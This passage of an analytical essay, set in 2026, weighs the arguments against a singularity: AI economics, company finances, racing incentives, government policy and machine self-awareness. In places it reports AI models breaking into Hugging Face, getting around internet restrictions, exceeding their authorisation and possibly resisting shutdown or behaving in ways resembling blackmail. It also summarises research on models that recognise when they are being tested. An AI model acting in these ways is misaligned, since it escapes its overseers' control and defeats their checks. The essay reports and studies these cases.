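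In the model, bringing Agent World forward by a year is worth about 60 per cent of annual output, with wide uncertainty. For the United States that would be about $18 trillion, so a company that captured 1 per cent of it would make around $185 billion. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual output would justify staying with tools. But a company that moves faster keeps part of the gain and leaves most of the risk to other people.

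The gains also depend heavily on how far automation goes. Economies where agents make up 10 to 50 per cent of researchers gain little. Where agents make up more than 90 per cent, the growth advantage exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045. If these figures are roughly right, companies have the strongest incentive to automate the last part of research, where people would still be checking the machines.

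### Revenue so far

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The loss looks worse than it is because it came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that their holders can convert into shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

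Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 per cent from the second. It had grown 145 per cent in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The figures are probably unaudited, because half-year accounts in American prospectuses usually are and the third-quarter figure came out separately.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). That figure is an annual rate calculated from recent sales, so OpenAI had not necessarily earned that much in a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion, and useful AI clearly has paying customers.

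Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, which is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Contracts that it is still planning or can cancel could nearly double the total. According to Hindustan Times, one agreement, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter. These commitments will pay off if sales keep growing fast, but a slowdown could ruin the company.

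Falling prices might support Sterling's argument better than a lack of customers does. Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak show the price of processing text with AI falling by 97 per cent in under two years, from $17 to 50 cents. If competition keeps pushing prices towards cost, users will get most of the benefit of better AI, and the companies that built it may earn little. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan says, however, that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. Even if the industry is unprofitable, it can keep building for as long as investors fund it.

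### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capex in 2026, according to guidance compiled in October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had expected to spend about $640 billion or more. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

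The table compares the companies' spending with the cash their businesses generate. It assumes that they spend $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025, and that spending keeps growing at that rate. Their businesses generated $498 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, 24 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The table assumes that they generate cash at the same pace for the rest of the year and that the total then grows by 24 per cent a year.

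| Year | Capex (billion dollars) | Cash from operations (billion dollars) | Shortfall (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 725 | 664 | 61 |
| 2027 | 1,283 | 823 | 460 |
| 2028 | 2,271 | 1,021 | 1,250 |
| 2029 | 4,020 | 1,266 | 2,754 |

The four companies would have to raise about $4.5 trillion from 2027 to 2029. Their capex in 2029 would equal roughly 3 per cent of today's world output (around $120 trillion), or 13 per cent of American output. Even in Sytsma's most generous simulations, only 10 per cent of output goes to computing hardware. If the growth continued until 2035, the four companies' annual capex would exceed today's world output.

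Revenue would also have to be much higher. If the equipment bought in 2029 lasted five years and investors wanted a 10 per cent return, it would have to earn about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs. That is about eight times the current annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and it would cover only the equipment bought in that one year. The comparison is rough because some of the equipment would serve other businesses, such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing.

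However, revenue has recently been growing much faster than capex. At 45 per cent a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would grow more than fourfold in a year. If revenue across the industry grew that fast for two more years, it would be much larger relative to capex. But Anthropic's quarterly growth rate has just fallen by more than two-thirds, and few companies of its size have grown fourfold in a year.

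The companies already need outside money. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five big technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites Bank of America's forecast that capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be growth of about 60 per cent for these four companies, though the bank may be counting a different group.

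Growth of 77 per cent a year therefore probably cannot last until 2029 unless AI revenue rises enough to transform the economy. Investors could end it much sooner if they doubt they will get their money back. Companies could still use the chips they already own for research.

### Reasons to hold back

A company that causes damage may have to pay for it. Anthropic tells investors that people could use its models for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and that autonomous systems can produce results nobody intended. But the threat of a lawsuit deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. In Miller's Foom, there might be no courts to hear the case. Even if there were, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, making it ten times worse does not increase the amount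 the company expects to pay.

Security failures are a more immediate deterrent because customers need to trust the product. *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models could try to "resist shutdown", conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". A bank that believes this has good reason to limit what it lets the models do.

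Such failures have already interrupted development. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

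Shelving a flagship model is expensive, which shows that companies will sometimes give up money for safety or their reputation. But most of these interruptions followed a failure, and the August ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed run.

### What competition does to restraint

A company loses more by pausing when its rivals carry on. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic acknowledges safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so even a short delay could be costly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth mainly to a period when its models were less useful than its rivals' models, which would mean that customers noticed the difference within months.

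Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower race. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and perhaps the money for its next model, while the danger falls only slightly because the other continues. If one expects the other to slow down, it can gain by continuing at full speed. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, even if both would be better off slowing down together. This incentive is strongest when the danger is shared but each company keeps its own profit. It is weaker when a company fears that its own model will cause an expensive accident, which may be why the pauses of 2026 happened.

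In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

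## Whether governments want it

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but a government could make every company under its authority slow down at once. Sterling's last premise was that no major power group wants to provoke a singularity. This is still nearly true, judging by what governments announce. They want economic growth, military strength and control over how people use AI, and none has made a singularity its official goal. But Vinge's argument does not depend on anyone wanting a singularity. A government can bring one closer by funding steps towards it, or by declining to stop the companies that take them.

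### What Washington has asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to an official request in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which almost exactly matches Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and priority for their suppliers under defence rules. It cannot enact these proposals, and the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its long report contained almost no evidence of a similar programme in China.

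In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the United States as in "a race for global technology dominance", and ExecutiveGov quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, invoking the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The project differs from what the commission wanted. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop" platform. In such a loop, AI proposes experiments, robotic laboratories carry them out, and the results improve the next proposal. This might greatly speed up science, but it is not a programme to build AI that designs its own successor.

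Washington hardly needs to fund such a programme. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital investment every two or three weeks. The companies mostly need permission from the government, and they have it. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give officials access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

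The White House accord of 29 September also relies on consent. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of these layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, while Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

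On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so even a spam filter counts as super intelligence. The order isn't necessarily an endorsement of Vinge's singularity, though it sounds like one, and American officials who talk about winning at SI may not mean anything superhuman.

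In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would also make the risks easier to deal with. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how companies report hacks and recommend better responses, but only under powers the government already has.

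### Controls on chips

American policy is much more restrictive towards China. Since October 2022 Washington has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. It has changed its rules on less advanced chips several times, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

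The ban still let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to close this gap. The rule, set out in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. In 100 days at 35 per cent of peak speed, these chips could perform about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than half a per cent of the computation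 used to train Grok 4.

The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any cluster that could train a frontier model. It restricts inference less, because a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres and run copies of a model it had already trained. The rule may also face a court challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to change that.

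These controls probably slow Chinese developers, but they may not delay a singularity. American companies can still buy the restricted chips. Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to find more efficient algorithms, and when they publish those algorithms, everyone's effective compute increases.

### China's plans and rules

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans emphasise using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. None of this requires a machine that improves itself, since a factory can get a lot out of today's models.

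Beijing also wants to stop depending on American chips. In 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for semiconductors, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip that was in wide use by 2025, has about four-fifths of the H100's peak speed. Making enough of these chips is harder because foreign export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and restrict its supply of high-bandwidth memory.

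Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while the country built its own chip industry, which he said was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, and the terms of the licences may have put buyers off. But if he is right about the orders, Beijing is giving up computing power now for independence later, which would be an odd choice if it expected the race to be over in two years.

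China's rules on AI services are stricter than anything in American federal law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make sure its output upholds "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules control what citizens see, and the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they barely restrict a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI.

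### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union can do more than either rival to regulate the models themselves. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) must publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold amount of computation.

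The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Act mostly exempts research before a model goes on sale. A company that kept its best model for internal research could argue that the duties didn't apply, even if that model was designing the next one. The Commission also wants Europe to compete, and it plans to support up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

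### The race argument

Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. The full argument is that a lead in AI would be decisive and rivals will not stop, so each country must go as fast as it can.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on whether it widens. Suppose one country is a year behind another on the same path. If capability grows exponentially and doubles every ten years, the leader is always 7 per cent ahead. If it grows hyperbolically and would reach infinity in year 20, the leader is 10 per cent ahead in year 10, 100 per cent ahead in year 19, and has 11 times the follower's capability about a month before year 20. The premise therefore makes most sense for someone who already expects a runaway version of Good's loop. A smaller lead could still matter in war, particularly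 in cyberattacks, but as an ordinary military advantage that countries gain and lose.

Technological leads are also hard to keep. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, and a spy could steal a model's file. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that saw a rival nearing AI dominance would sabotage the project, by hacking it or, at worst, by attacking its data centres. If this is right, trying to win outright is dangerous even for the leader.

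The belief that rivals will not stop has better support. The Chinese government keeps putting money into chips, and Trump has said that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. But a rival that wants AI in every factory is not necessarily racing to build a machine that outperforms every human mind. The evidence is also partly circular, since each government treats the other's hurry as proof that it must hurry too. States have sometimes agreed to hold back. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on missile defences and a ban on biological weapons. The missile treaty lasted 30 years, but the Soviet Union violated the weapons ban by secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. Inspectors can see large missile sites much more easily than small laboratories. AI is somewhere between the two in how easily it can be monitored, because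 satellites can find the data centres but not the algorithms.

Even if both of these premises are true, it doesn't follow that a country should go as fast as possible, because speed may raise the chance that someone loses control of the result. Let $p$ be a country's chance of winning, $r$ the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and $v$ the value of a rival's victory, where its own victory is worth 1. The expected value is

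$$(1-r)\,[\,p + (1-p)\,v\,]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying raises a government's chance of winning if humanity survives, $p$, from 40 to 60 per cent, and the risk of extinction, $r$, from 5 to 20 per cent. Let $v$ be the value of a rival's victory as a fraction of the value of its own. If $v$ is 0.5, caution scores 0.665 and haste 0.64. If $v$ is zero, caution scores 0.38 and haste 0.48. Haste scores higher when $v$ is below 0.4, and caution scores higher when it is above. So two officials who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing if one thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction.

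Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams generally made disaster more likely. Letting the teams know how far along their rivals were also made it more likely in many cases, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to give up more safety.

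### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the pressure to slow down has come from inside the industry. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for slower development, as did Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally.

A sequel on 30 November turned this into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* reports that Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, which would directly slow Good's loop. If each model takes two months to train,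 a 60-day wait would cut the maximum from six generations a year to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three, although companies could still improve existing models in the meantime.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He accepts that rivals will not stop but denies that this requires going at full speed. His position makes sense only if whoever is ahead has time to spare. His critics doubt that slower development would be safe anyway. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, their bill would also suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department set safety requirements, and could send executives who broke the law to prison for decades.

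Voters seem sympathetic to some limits on AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They put the new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate, well below the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Some Republicans might support new rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" regulation but, in Frudd's report, "not if it's going to destroy trillions of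 dollars of value."

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A country that fears falling behind has less reason to hurry if its rival slows down too. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each side warn the other about serious incidents.

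According to Bessent, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control".

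This is more than the two governments had before, since Trump said as recently as 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. It could prevent an accidental war. But nothing either side has announced would limit the size of a training run or the use of AI in AI research, and Bessent said in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead. A wider agreement also looks unlikely for now. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

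### What a state could slow

Governments can control hardware most easily, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The United States has used this control against China's developers but has not capped the computing power that its own developers can use. Governments can also control the release of models fairly easily, because companies have to sell them openly. China requires approval for many AI services offered to the public, and Europe can now remove a model from its market.

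Research inside a company is much harder to slow. A regulator would need to know what the company's models were doing from day to day, which is why Amodei's plan depends on evaluators with the same access as employees. Even then, the rules would bind only companies within the government's reach, and no government can recall a published algorithm.

There is no public evidence that any major government has ordered its own leading developers to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves initiated the 2026 pauses. Sterling was therefore roughly right about what governments want, but he should not have found it reassuring. The US and Chinese governments both say people must stay in control of AI, but neither has limited how much of AI development a company may automate.

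## Whether anyone would pay for a self-aware machine

Sterling wrote in his 2013 essay for Edge that machines were no closer to self-awareness than they had been in the 1960s. Other sceptics of the time expected no change, arguing that a machine with a mind of its own would be a worse product, so nobody would pay to develop it. This argument is sensible for cars and toasters, but it counts against a singularity only if a singularity requires a self-aware machine and machines never acquire properties that nobody asked for.

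### Sentience, self-knowledge and goals

The word "self-aware" covers at least three properties. The first is sentience, the capacity for felt experience, such as pain. The second is functional self-awareness, which means that a system has information about itself and its situation and can use it, whether or not it feels anything. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low has a little of this. The third is having goals of its own, which means pursuing aims that nobody gave it, perhaps against its owner's wishes.

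Self-knowledge, goals of its own and sentience can each exist in a system without the others. A newborn can presumably feel pain but knows next to nothing about itself. A trading program with a badly written objective could pursue something its owner never wanted without feeling anything. Engineers can check a system's reports about itself against measurements of its internal workings, and they can infer its goals, with some difficulty, from what it does, but there is no agreed test for sentience. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay by the head of Microsoft's AI division, cites a survey that lists 22 theories of consciousness.

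### The case that nobody would build one

Naam set out the incentive argument most fully. He believes that conscious machines are possible, because a brain is only matter, but he expected companies not to build them. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Sentience would not improve a product and might spoil it.
2. Creating it would take a research project of unknown length and cost.
3. A sentient machine would cause moral and legal trouble.
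4. Companies and their investors will therefore leave it alone.

To show how sentience could spoil a product, he imagined a self-driving car that had opinions, asked for a raise or refused to enter certain neighbourhoods. He also asked whether switching off a sentient machine would be murder, whether researchers could experiment on it, and what would happen if it wanted to vote. He thought investors and universities would avoid these moral questions, and that research would slow tremendously if they came up.

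The car in Naam's example is a bad product because it has goals of its own, not because it feels anything. A car that enjoyed every journey but went where its owner told it to go would still sell. The moral questions arise mainly if the car can feel. Because Naam gives his car both goals and feelings, a single objection seems to cover both.

In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross had already made a similar argument against superhuman AI. He assumed that engineers would have to build human-equivalent AI first, and he thought this unlikely because human intelligence evolved to keep human bodies alive. He expected engineers to copy the useful parts of human intelligence and leave out sleep, laziness and private motives. Stross did not want a robot housekeeper that watched television all day, or "an abandoned software development project"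 that could sue him for maintenance.

He was more interested in the novelist Karl Schroeder's suggestion that designers could build an AI whose sense of self centred on its user. It would treat the user's needs as its own and would be very unlikely to raise its own intelligence. Bill Garthright, a blogger who discussed the essay, asked who decides when the machine and its owner disagree about what the owner needs. The same question applies to any AI agent that acts on a vague instruction, whether or not it has a sense of self.

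Hanson, in *Stross on Singularity*, replied that most thoughtful believers in a singularity also expect designers to make AI helpful and leave out human failings. But knowing that AI will differ from people doesn't help much in predicting when powerful AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. This seems right, since designing better chips doesn't require laziness or an interest in watching sport.

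Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, wrote mainly about what people should build rather than what they would build. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own and that nobody should mistake for persons. She argues that a robot minds being frustrated only if somebody programs it to find frustration distressing, so manufacturers should not do that. They should also back up its memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a fire hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot. Her main worry is that if people blame a robot for the harm it does, the company that built it or the army that sent it will escape responsibility. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

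The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted "tools, not colleagues", points out in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and that artificial ones could not make credible promises. Prison would be little punishment for a robot, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software, so it would have little to lose by breaking a contract. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), the transcript of a debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, Dennett compared building such machines to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible in principle but will never happen because it would be expensive and foolish.

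People may build such machines even if they have a duty not to. Dennett himself wrote that keeping machines from becoming agents "will take some doing". In the debate, Chalmers described the pressure to make them more autonomous. Navigation software only suggested a route until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route by itself. In finance and war, waiting for a person's approval causes delay, so people will have strong incentives to let the machine act. Dennett answered that if market pressure did lead to genuinely autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", though the danger isn't evidence that it won't happen.

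### What customers pay for

People do pay for machines that seem to have feelings, and it takes little to make a machine seem that way. Dennett recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the very simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was dismayed at how easily it persuaded people that they were having a heart-to-heart conversation. Dennett later worked on Cog, an MIT robot that was nowhere near conscious. One of his teaching assistants shook its hand and screamed "It's alive!", although the arm was not attached to Cog's shoulder. Colleagues told Bryson, without prompting, that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that did not work at all.

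Language models are far more convincing. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* recounts that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules, and Noema notes that this did not show he was wrong.

In 2019 Dennett expected care of the elderly to become the major market for AI, because old people would want a companion as well as help with tasks such as brushing their teeth. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model that August, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

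Suleyman cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. Records of what people type suggest a much smaller share. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 2 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent games and role play. Its data omit apps that sell only companionship, so total demand is uncertain, but it is clearly large enough to support products.

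None of this demand requires a machine that feels. Customers pay for the responses and cannot check whether the machine feels anything. If a company spent billions on real sentience, it could not prove to customers that it had succeeded, and a rival could imitate the result for almost nothing. Some lonely people would no doubt pay extra for a companion that really cared about them, but they would be buying the belief that it does. Naam's first step therefore holds up well on sentience. He predicted that people would want the "semblance of sentience" and be happy with artifice.

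Functional self-awareness, by contrast, makes a product better. An assistant is more useful if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or which files it has already changed. Customers also want agents that can choose their own sub-goals. Suleyman writes that an agent becomes less useful the more of these somebody has to specify in advance. Customers do not want an agent that chooses its own final goal, or one that reaches theirs by unacceptable means, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Naam is right that a car with opinions is hard to sell, but the lack of demand did not prevent OpenAI from ending up with something similar.

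Suleyman worries about "seemingly conscious AI", which he defines as AI that has all the outward signs of consciousness but is blank inside. In August 2025 he thought developers could build it within two or three years using existing methods. He expects some people to believe it is conscious and campaign for its rights, distracting society from the welfare of people and animals. He wants companies to design their AI to break the illusion at times. He also writes, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that AI must not "trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers".

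Suleyman says that such a system "will not arise by accident", because somebody would have to combine the ingredients. But the ingredients he lists include a good memory, an empathetic personality, planning and the freedom to use tools, and he expects each to be valuable to billions of people. If each feature sells by itself, companies could end up combining them all even if none of them wanted the resulting system. Vinge made a similar argument about the singularity itself.

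### Self-knowledge as a by-product

The incentive argument assumes that machines will not become self-aware if nobody wants them to. Human evolution gives some reason to doubt this. In *How to Build a Self-Conscious Machine*, the novelist Hugh Howey argues that human self-consciousness has no purpose. He says brains evolved to guess what other people were thinking, and that people also apply this ability to themselves, inventing explanations of their own behaviour that are usually wrong. Howey concludes that building self-consciousness into a machine would be silly, but on his account it appeared in people despite being useless. His theory is speculative, and he doubts that machines will become self-conscious just by getting better at reading people, but it shows how an unwanted property can arise alongside a useful one.

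Training can easily produce by-products, because it rewards results without specifying how the model should reach them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer risky options in a series of choices, using examples that never described this preference. When the researchers asked the model about itself, it reported a strong appetite for risk. It had usable information about its own behaviour that nobody had deliberately supplied.

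Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

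A model could recognise that it is being tested by noticing that tests read artificially, much as a spam filter recognises spam, so this ability is not evidence that the model feels anything. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated safety check. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse. No customer or developer would ask for the ability to recognise tests, because it makes a model harder to check.

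Asking a model about its inner states is a poor test of self-knowledge, because it can imitate the many descriptions of inner states in its training text. Lindsey (2026), working at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text) while it read a passage in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control passage. The difference represented "all caps". He added this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

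When Lindsey injected a concept into the right layer of the network at the right strength, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 detected and correctly named it about 20 per cent of the time. They reported it before the injection had affected any words from which they could have inferred it. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response, and the model described it as an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to use a record of its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it intended a word.

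Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The model must also not have inferred the state from its own output, and it must represent the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition. The models failed in most trials, and the details they added, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may have been invented. Lindsey says he is not addressing whether AI systems have subjective experience.

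His results give some support to the idea that introspection is a by-product of capability, because the two most capable models he tested did best. But two models are too few to establish a trend. The last stage of training also mattered. For some older models, versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better than the versions it sold. The two best models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

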